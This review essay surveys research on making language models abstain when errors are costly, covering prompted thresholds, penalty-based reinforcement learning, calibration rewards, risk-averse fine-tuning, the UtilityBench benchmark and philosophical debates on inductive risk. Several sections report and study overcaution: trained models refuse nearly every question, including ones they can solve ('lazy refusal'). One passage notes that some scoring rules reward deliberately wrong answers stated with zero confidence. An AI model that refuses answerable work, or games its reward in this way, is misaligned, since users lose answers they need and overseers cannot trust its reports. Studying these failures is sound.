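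How a prompt offers abstention matters more. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. On that prompt alone, Gemma would have looked like the models that ignore the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later response shows what a well-chosen prompt can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how Gemma would react to an ordinary user's wording.

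The type of question also seems to matter. Across three of the studies, GPT-5 mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without any mention of stakes and between 15 and 35% of PopQA questions depending on the reward, but its abstention rate on RiskEval problems hardly changed. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for isolated facts, which a model either has or lacks. On a mathematics or science problem, it can nearly always reach some answer and may then be less likely to withhold it. This is only a plausible explanation, because no study has varied the task while keeping the prompt the same across all these tests.

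Moon used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues but got different results, probably because the models differed in ability. On a related set of SimpleQA questions, Moon's four final checkpoints did not detectably abstain more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. Size alone is not enough to make models more cautious, since the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested were also at the frontier in 2025.

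Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count abstentions, because models often express doubt without explicitly declining to answer. For one OLMo 3 reasoning model, a language model grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked for an explicit refusal in the first sentence counted 1%.

The newest model named in these studies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dates from March 2026, and later models may respond better. An abstention rate alone can't show whether they do, because a single line in the prompt can raise it from 20% to 91%. Moon recommends also reporting whether decisions on the same question change consistently as the threshold rises, and which questions the model answers. A model that declines nine questions in ten at every threshold would look safe at t = 0.9, but it would be of little use to someone who only needs answers that are more likely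 right than wrong.

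## Training models with rewards that penalise errors more than abstention

A penalty that appears only in the prompt seldom makes a model as cautious as it should be, so several groups have put the penalty into the training reward. In reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a program already checks each answer, so it only has to subtract points for errors and give zero for "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) compared such a reward, with L = 1, to the usual one of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the usual reward, but with the penalty the model kept abstaining on some questions.

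### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, and they trained a separate model for each value of L. They began with logic puzzles about five to seven islanders, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. The model has to work out which islanders are the liars. The small model Qwen3-1.7B almost never abstained when trained with L = 0, and it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones.

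The results on competition mathematics were less dramatic. The table shows how Qwen3.5-4B performed on 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset.

| L in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
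| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising L from 0 to 1 nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Later increases lose more correct answers for each error avoided. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 loses about 7.6 correct answers per error avoided, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks an error is more than 7.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

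To see whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the L = 0 model did on the problems each cautious model declined. It solved 34% of those declined by the L = 1 model and 75% of those declined by the L = 10 model, compared with 88% of all problems. If it had answered every problem the L = 10 model declined, it would still have lost an average of 1.7 points per problem under the L = 10 penalty. The L = 10 model's refusals were therefore reasonable for a system that couldn't tell which of those problems it would get right, but they withheld many correct answers.

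Medical questions, which depend more on knowledge, show the same pattern at a much lower level of ability. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, got 50% right when it answered everything. With L = 5, it answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. It earned 0.016 points per question, barely more than it would have earned by never answering. The caution carried over to MedQA, which has long case descriptions instead of short recall questions. The same model answered 6% of the MedQA questions and got 86% of those answers right.

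A user can undo some of this caution by asking again. Mohamadi and colleagues consider repeated asking useful, because a model that abstains on one attempt may find the solution on another. On the logic puzzles, allowing the L = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5 to 92.5% and cut abstention from 19.5 to 0.5%. The share of wrong or unusable answers therefore rose from 3 to 7%. The gain in correct answers outweighs the added errors at L = 1 but not if L is above 3.75, so in a high-stakes setting a button for regenerating an answer counteracts the training.

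### When training ends in refusing everything

At L = 20, the logic-puzzle model stopped answering altogether. This was a failure of training, since the L = 10 model would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under the same scoring. In the medical experiment, the L = 10 model abstained on more than 99% of questions. This was more justified, because the threshold was 91% and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the few questions they chose to answer.

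*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) recorded the failure during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially solved about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. With L at about 3, which requires 75% confidence, its accuracy passed the threshold within 40 training steps and it went on answering 94% of the problems. With L at about 9, which requires 90% confidence, accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other before the model almost entirely stopped answering. Both trained models abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

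Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why training can silence good answers along with bad ones. Let a be the probability that the model answers and m the expected score of an answer. The expected reward is a × m, and a training step changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to

a(1 − a) × m

If answers lose points on average at the start of training, a falls. Because all questions share the same parameters, it can fall even for questions the model answers well. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.01 at a = 0.01, so the signal that could bring back the good answers is 25 times weaker. If a developer samples eight replies to a question that the model answers 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight are abstentions and the model learns nothing from the reward.

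Developers usually rely on the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent this, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. Their proofs cover simplified models. In experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model stopped answering questions it could still solve, while a 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again in the single run they report. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar recovery at L = 10, where abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300.

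A common training method can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong. The wrong reply's reward is −L, the average is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong reply's standardised score is −√7, whatever L is. If the one answer is correct, its score is +√7. Errors and correct answers then count equally, so the model would learn from such groups to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, even with L = 4.5, where the threshold should be 82%. Omitting the division avoids the problem, as in the GRPO variant that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

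*KARL* (2026) traces the collapse to early training, when most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it has found many correct answers. Refusing also takes less work than answering, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, calls the result "lazy refusal". Its remedy is to reduce the reward for refusing a question the model is likely to get right, and for any refusal while the model is refusing too often. This may keep the model answering, but the model's caution then depends on the adjustment as well as on how harmful an error is.

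Grading mistakes also push the model toward abstaining. If the grader marks a share e of correct answers as wrong, answering is worthwhile only when p is at least t/(1 − e). With L = 9 and e = 10%, that is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the model should never answer. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Mohamadi and colleagues found that between 10 and 21% of the answers marked wrong on MATH differed from the reference only in notation, although these were only about 1% of all replies. High penalties therefore need a more reliable grader, but free-text answers are harder to check than numbers, and many of the questions people worry about most, such as whether a treatment suits a particular patient, have no answer key.

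### One model that reads its penalty from the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient when users have different stakes. An alternative is to vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt, so that a single model might learn to adjust. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, drawing the penalty L at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

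A model that ignores the stated penalty is in effect training on the average one, and their figures suggest that this lowers its score very little. The average score over the five penalties is 0.682 points per problem if each user gets the model trained for their own penalty, and 0.654 if everyone gets the L = 2 model. Learning to use the penalty in the prompt could therefore have raised the average score by only about 0.03 points, and the noise from penalties that changed with every question would have made that gain harder to learn.

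Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success. The team, led from ByteDance, drew the threshold t uniformly from 0 to 1, stated it in the prompt and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. The model did not adjust its abstention to the stated threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The choice of thresholds may explain the excess refusals. A threshold of 0.999 carries a penalty of 999, and the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that ignores the stated threshold does best by never answering.

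In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with stated thresholds. To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained one version with a reward that followed the stated threshold and a control with a reward that always used 0.75. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the control. The changing reward therefore did not cause the models' small response to the stated threshold.

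They also point out that the training update can fail to reflect the penalty for errors. Their scoring gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, and the update compares each reply's score with the average for its group. If every reply in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison cancels the change. The update therefore depends on t only in groups that mix answers and abstentions, and a model that starts out answering almost everything will produce few such groups.

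### Training the confidence and applying the threshold later

Wu, Liu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. They had the model output a confidence q with each answer, and a program withheld the answer if q was below the user's threshold. They computed the reward for q by averaging the penalty reward over every threshold a user might choose.

The derivation is easiest with the equivalent scoring in which a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. For thresholds up to q, the system answers and earns 1 if it is right. For higher thresholds it abstains and earns t. With all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the average is

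q × correct + (1 − q²)/2

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Doubling this and subtracting 1, which changes no decision, gives

2q × correct − q²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p. For p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.45. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule. Stating p gives an expected reward of p², so the model also gains from finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

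Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used the same reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, in their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They write the reward as one point for a correct answer minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome, which expands to the same expression.

Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for correctness, can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is a point for being correct minus the log loss of the stated confidence. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. A reward that scores only the stated confidence has a similar flaw, because a model that never answers and reports zero confidence scores perfectly. Something like this may explain why, in *On the effectiveness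 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of mathematics problems before training, 98.8% after training with a squared-error reward and 99.9% after training with a log-loss reward.

Averaging over thresholds also requires an explicit choice of how to weight them, which a scoring rule normally leaves implicit. Equal weighting puts only a tenth of the weight on thresholds above 0.9 and a hundredth on those above 0.99, so it does little to make confidence accurate where the stakes of error are very high. Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which gives each tenfold increase in L the same weight, up to a cut-off that keeps the reward bounded. On hard mathematics, this version raised the ratio of right to wrong answers by more than equal weighting did, although its confidence was slightly worse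 at ranking answers (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.90).

The table shows the equally weighted version, trained only on mathematics. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and SimpleQA tests obscure facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, were simply asked for their confidence.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
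| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B with trained confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 55% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The result on mathematics is impressive for a small model. It became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its accuracy was no lower than the 36% it reached with the ordinary reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a skill that is independent of knowledge and transfers to new subjects. The model's improved ability to rank right answers above wrong ones transferred, but its confidence scores were still far too high. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, it made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 54% of the SimpleQA questions,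 whereas always abstaining would have been right on 94%.

They also tested a confidence score from the critic, a second network that their reinforcement learning algorithm trains to predict the reward. The score is the critic's prediction at the end of an answer. It had the lowest calibration error of all on BeyondAIME, at 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. The calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, which was better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but much worse than on HotpotQA. With either study's method, a developer would therefore have to recalibrate the system for a new subject before relying on a threshold such as 0.9.

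### Whether the penalty belongs inside the model or outside it

With perfect calibration, the two approaches would make the same decisions. To compare them in practice, Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on MATH and applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to its stated confidence. The scores below use the Reinforced Hesitation rule.

| L | RLCR with threshold: correct | Wrong | Score | Trained at this L: correct | Wrong | Score |
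| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 0.80 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 0.69 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 0.52 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 0.17 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 0.35 |

Training with the penalty did better at each of these values, and by a wide margin at L = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a model trained for one penalty can devote its capacity to learning when to answer at that penalty, instead of learning an accurate confidence for every threshold. It may also learn when further work on a problem is worth the risk, which it can't learn from a filter applied to finished answers.

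Part of the gap, however, comes from the choice of cut-off. The RLCR results for L = 2 and L = 5 are almost identical, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between 0.67 and 0.83. Above 0.83, its stated confidence was too low, and the 0.91 cut-off used at L = 10 discarded nearly half of the correct answers. Using the 0.83 cut-off at L = 10 would have raised the score from 0.17 to 0.23, closing about a third of the gap. A developer with labelled questions could discover this in an afternoon without retraining the model.

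Terven and colleagues found the opposite ranking on factual questions. They trained the answering model by reinforcement learning and, as a separate approach, left the original model unchanged and trained a selector to predict whether its answers were right. The selector learned from four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They then recalibrated its predictions on another 500 questions and released an answer only if the prediction exceeded the threshold t. The table averages results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. It uses their scoring of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

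| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of four reinforcement learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions. In a partial check, a human reviewer judged 40 of 150 sampled responses to be correct although the automatic grader had marked them wrong. The selector kept its advantage after this check.

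The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. The differences between the versions changed direction from one random seed to another, and each run used only 504 questions, half the number originally planned, to save time. The comparison therefore shows only what a small amount of training achieves, and is not evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention. The selector's three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. But every method scored below zero on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, so training a selector on one kind of question doesn't yet make a system safe to use on another.

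An external threshold seems the better default, because one model can then serve people with different stakes and anyone can inspect or change the threshold. Training with the penalty is most attractive when the stakes are high, known in advance and the same for every question, and when a program can check the answers.

### Teaching the decision rule with examples

A model can learn to use costs stated in its prompt, even though prompted penalties failed in reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues taught six small Gemma and Qwen models to do this with ordinary supervised training on worked examples. The models had to choose between acting and holding back. In one case, the choice is whether to offer support to a student who has failed every first-year course. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then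 drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 9.1%.

For each of 200 cases from 20 datasets, they first asked for the probability without mentioning any costs. They then presented the same case with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, such as insurance, betting or a direct statement of how much worse one error is than the other. They measured two ways a decision can go wrong. Belief distortion is how much the stated probability changes once costs are mentioned, after allowing for random variation. Decision error is the share of choices that contradict the probability stated in the same reply.

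Before training, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, mentioning the stakes changed their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, and between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted their own stated probability. The training examples paired each model's original probability with the choice that follows from it. Afterwards, mentioning the stakes changed the probabilities by 0.02 to 0.12, and decision errors fell for every model, including on subjects absent from training.

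The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the costs. When training left out a whole type of description, 16 to 43% of their choices on that type were still inconsistent. Training on examples that wrote out the expected-cost calculation worked better, and three of the larger models then made inconsistent choices on fewer than 2% of the familiar descriptions. On unfamiliar types, however, three models did worse than their untrained versions had done when asked to reason step by step. Training had improved the models' handling of particular formats more than their ability to recognise the same decision in a new one.

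Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models notice when a cost is missing. In half of the items, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how many minutes the support takes to arrange. The model should then name what is missing, because no choice is justified. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was or wasn't missing in 11 to 43% of items. After training, Gemma 4 E2B did so in 85% of items and the other five models in at least 93%. The models made worse decisions when they also had to spot missing costs, so the researchers used one trained model to spot them and another to decide the complete cases. This combination was the most accurate system in five of the six model families and sizes, at 88 to 99%.

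Because the examples use the model's own probability, this training doesn't require known correct answers, so developers can use it in many areas where they can't use reinforcement learning with a checking program. For the same reason, it can't correct a bad estimate. If the model estimates that the student has a 5% chance of dropping out and the true figure is 20%, the trained model will consistently fail to act when it should. Developers would still have to calibrate the probabilities separately.

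### Training on the worst outcomes

All these methods maximise an average, so many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of only the worst α share of outcomes, so at α = 100% it is the ordinary average. Suppose one model does no harm in nine replies out of ten and 20 units of harm in the tenth, while another does 3 units every time. The first has the lower average harm, 2 units against 3. But the worst 20% of its replies average 10 units, against 3 for the second, so a developer who uses CVaR with α = 20% would choose the second.

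For a single choice between answering and abstaining, applying CVaR has the same effect as raising the error penalty. An answer pays only when

p ≥ 1 − α/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and α = 20%, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.98, which is what the ordinary rule gives for L = 49. If L already reflects the full harm of an error, adding CVaR counts some of that harm twice. CVaR makes more sense when the reward understates the worst outcomes or when people are willing to give up some average benefit to avoid them.

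Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to preference training. At each step, the model generated a batch of replies and learned only from those with the lowest rewards. Because it also needed good examples early on, they trained it on whole batches at first and narrowed the selection gradually. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, however negative its opening. On a scale where higher is more positive, GPT-2 scored −2.61 on the most negative openings before any training, −1.16 after ordinary preference training and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse version's text was slightly less fluent, with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts sample text, rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

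That method fixes α during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose α the user can choose afterwards. Using α to adjust some of the model's parameters directly gave better control than putting it in the prompt, and added about 1% more parameters. This is consistent with the weak effect of prompted penalties on MATH. Adjusting parameters in the same way might help one model respond to different values of L, though their experiments did not include factual errors.

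They trained the adjustable model at α levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% and tested it at the levels in between. On a test of harmful replies, it scored 8.54 at α = 20%, almost the same as the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for that level. A model trained only at 90% scored 5.57. But a model trained only at 10% scored 8.48 and stayed within 0.06 points of the adjustable model at the other three test levels, so a developer could have trained for just the strictest level on that task. The adjustable model had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, scoring 0.90 against 0.79 at α = 80%, although results varied considerably between runs.

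Both studies used trained classifiers to score tone, toxicity or harmfulness. To use CVaR against false statements, developers would need a reward that reflects how much harm each falsehood does, which a program that only checks whether an answer is right cannot provide.

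## Who sets the cost of an error, and who should weigh it

A reward or threshold that reflects harm needs a figure for how bad each error would be, and users rarely give one. For example, someone who asks which drug treats a tremor doesn't add that a wrong answer would do 15 times as much harm as a right one would do good. The developer can supply a figure, or the model can infer one from the question. The model can also report how sure it is and let the user weigh the possible harm.

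### Putting a price on 15,000 errors

Lei and colleagues made the most direct attempt to supply the figures. In their benchmark, UtilityBench, each of the 15,000 questions has its own error penalty L. Half have a checkable answer and come from 17 existing test sets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half lack the information needed for an answer or contain a contradiction, so the right response is to refuse.

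| Response | Question with an answer | Question without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | +1 | not possible |
| Any other answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −2 | +1 |

To estimate L, language models compared 18,750 groups of four questions, with each question appearing in about five groups. In each group, a model picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Two models judged every group. A third judged it if they disagreed, and two more did if there was still no majority.

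The researchers then used a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn these choices into a cost L for an error on each question. In this model, the chance that a judge considers an error on question a worse than one on question b is L_a/(L_a + L_b). The comparisons determine only the ratios between costs, so the researchers had to choose the unit. They set the median cost to 2 because people in experiments with money seem to weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

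### Scoring the order of the mistakes

The benchmark's main measure, UtilityAUC, takes account of which answers a model is most confident about. The evaluator ranks the model's responses by confidence, keeps the top k, replaces the rest with refusals and computes the average utility. Repeating this for every k gives a curve, and the area A under it is rescaled between the worst and best areas possible on the same questions:

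UtilityAUC = (A − A_worst) / (A_best − A_worst)

Suppose two systems give the same answers to three answerable questions. One answer is right (L = 2) and two are wrong (L = 1 and L = 9). Both systems are most confident in the right answer, but system S is next most confident in the wrong answer with L = 1, and system T in the one with L = 9.

| Answers kept | Average utility, S | Average utility, T |
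| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

S has a UtilityAUC of 0.74 and T of 0.48, although their accuracy and their risk-coverage curves are identical.

The main comparison of 20 models made little use of this property. Most commercial models don't provide internal probabilities, so every answer got a confidence of 1 and every refusal a 0. The results therefore depend mostly on what each model answered and how often. On a subset of 3,000 questions, using the models' stated confidence for the ranking raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

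### Results for 20 models

All 20 models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and were told to refuse unless they were confident and had enough information. The table shows five of them. The shares of wrong answers and needless refusals are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Wrong | Refused | Unanswerable: refused | UtilityAUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
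| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 25.1% | 14.1% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.3% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 30.8% | 9.4% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. On questions that had an answer, Sol got more right, got fewer wrong and refused less often. But it answered 38% of the unanswerable ones, compared with GPT-5's 20%. Lei and colleagues take results like this as evidence of a gap between solving problems and making responsible decisions. Sol's main weakness here seems to be the narrower one of failing to notice that a question has no answer, which is a different fault from misjudging harm.

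Reasoning had a similar effect. In four models, switching it on raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but made the models 9 to 24 points less likely to refuse unanswerable ones. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, barely changed for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, and fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5.

The scores need careful reading, because the published mean and median costs imply that a system that refused every question would score at least 0.70, better than three of the 20 models. Refusal is the correct response to half of the benchmark's questions, and few real users ask such a mix.

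The penalty for a needless refusal matters too. At the chosen penalty of 2, the rule that penalizes such refusals sets the threshold for a question of median error cost at zero, so any guess is better than refusing if the model knows the question has an answer. The ranking of models stays much the same for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changes substantially at 16 and above. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refuses often, does best when the penalty is low, while GPT-5.6 Sol moves up the ranking as the penalty increases.

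### Inferring stakes that nobody stated

UtilityBench doesn't give the models L, so it can also test whether they work out the stakes themselves. Four models answered every question under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to refuse unless confident, and with an instruction to first assess the consequences of an error and be cautious if they were serious.

| Model | No instruction | Refuse unless confident | Assess the consequences |
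| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The instruction about consequences did worse than the plain one for three of the four models. This doesn't prove that they can't judge stakes, since any prompt that produces more refusals has an advantage on this benchmark. Comparing results across subjects is more informative. As the average severity of an error rose from one subject to the next, losses from needless refusals didn't rise to match for either Gemini 3.6 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model seems to answer about as readily when the stakes are high as when they are low, so Gemini's tendency to refuse helps it in high-stakes subjects, while Sol's tendency to answer helps it in low-stakes ones.

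### What the cost scale measures

The judges rated each question as a whole, so every wrong answer to it gets the same penalty. One question describes a 51-year-old woman with tremors in both hands and asks which of four drugs is the best treatment, without giving a diagnosis. Sol chose propranolol and Gemini refused. The penalty is 14.56 for any wrong drug, although some must be more dangerous than others. For the lift, the same scheme would penalize understating the capacity as much as overstating it.

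The size of the numbers is also hard to interpret. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a large ratio when judges choose consistently, even when the difference they agree on is small. Nearly everyone would agree that losing £20 is worse than losing £10, so the model would assign a very large ratio to losses that differ by a factor of two. The scale is therefore more reliable for ranking errors than for setting penalties, but a confidence threshold depends on the size of the penalties.

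To check the order, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71. Some of that agreement could come from students and models all placing medical questions above trivia. Lei and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the models' costs within each of 38 groups of similar questions, and none of 9,999 shuffles matched the original correlation. So people and models agree to some extent within a group, though the test doesn't show how closely.

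Some penalties look odd. One question describes two named women who approach a man in a bar and asks which of them was a prostitute, with no evidence about either. Sol named one, and the penalty for that is 4.41, slightly less than the 4.77 for a wrong definition of hearsay. Reasonable people could dispute this ranking, and a developer who adopted the scale would be deciding it for every user.

### Whether the speaker should weigh the costs at all

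Even if we knew the cost of every error, we would still have to decide whether the model should be the one to weigh those costs. In the 1950s, philosophers of science had much the same argument about scientists.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He was describing in words the threshold rule that Chow expressed as a formula four years later.

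Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the premise that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify which. A single verdict can't serve both the physician and the veterinarian, because they need different standards of evidence. Applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for anyone with less to lose. The scientist should therefore report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide.

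Jeffrey also allows the alternative of making a separate decision about the hypothesis for each use. That would be hopeless for a textbook author, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it could in principle do it.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argued that stating that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that it is p, which requires a value judgment like any other acceptance. Jeffrey replies that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but concedes that this objection is one of the most serious against his view. He also admits that science doesn't seem to fit his view in practice, since physics books list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

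The objection is weaker when applied to a single report from a language model, because the model can compute a confidence score without anybody deciding whether the evidence for that score is good enough. But somebody chose how to train the model to produce that score. A squared-error reward, for instance, does little to make confidence accurate above 0.99, where a nurse may need it. Choosing a reward that puts more weight on high thresholds means judging whose decisions matter most.

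Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take such risks long before they report a result, in choices that the people who use the result never see.

In the main example, regulators set limits on dioxin using a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, a panel of seven settled its disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while one who calls them all malignant risks needless costs to industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve the problem, because the higher doses left visible damage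 on the slides.

Calibrating a model involves similar choices. Graders have to mark borderline answers right or wrong, and lenient grading trains the model to state higher confidence. A user who sees "90%" can't correct for how lenient the grading was.

Douglas also argues that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists share the ordinary duty to consider the foreseeable results of being wrong. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by broadening the assumption about the form in which they must report results. The form also matters for chatbots, because a model that replies in ordinary words has to choose between "probably" and "almost certainly".

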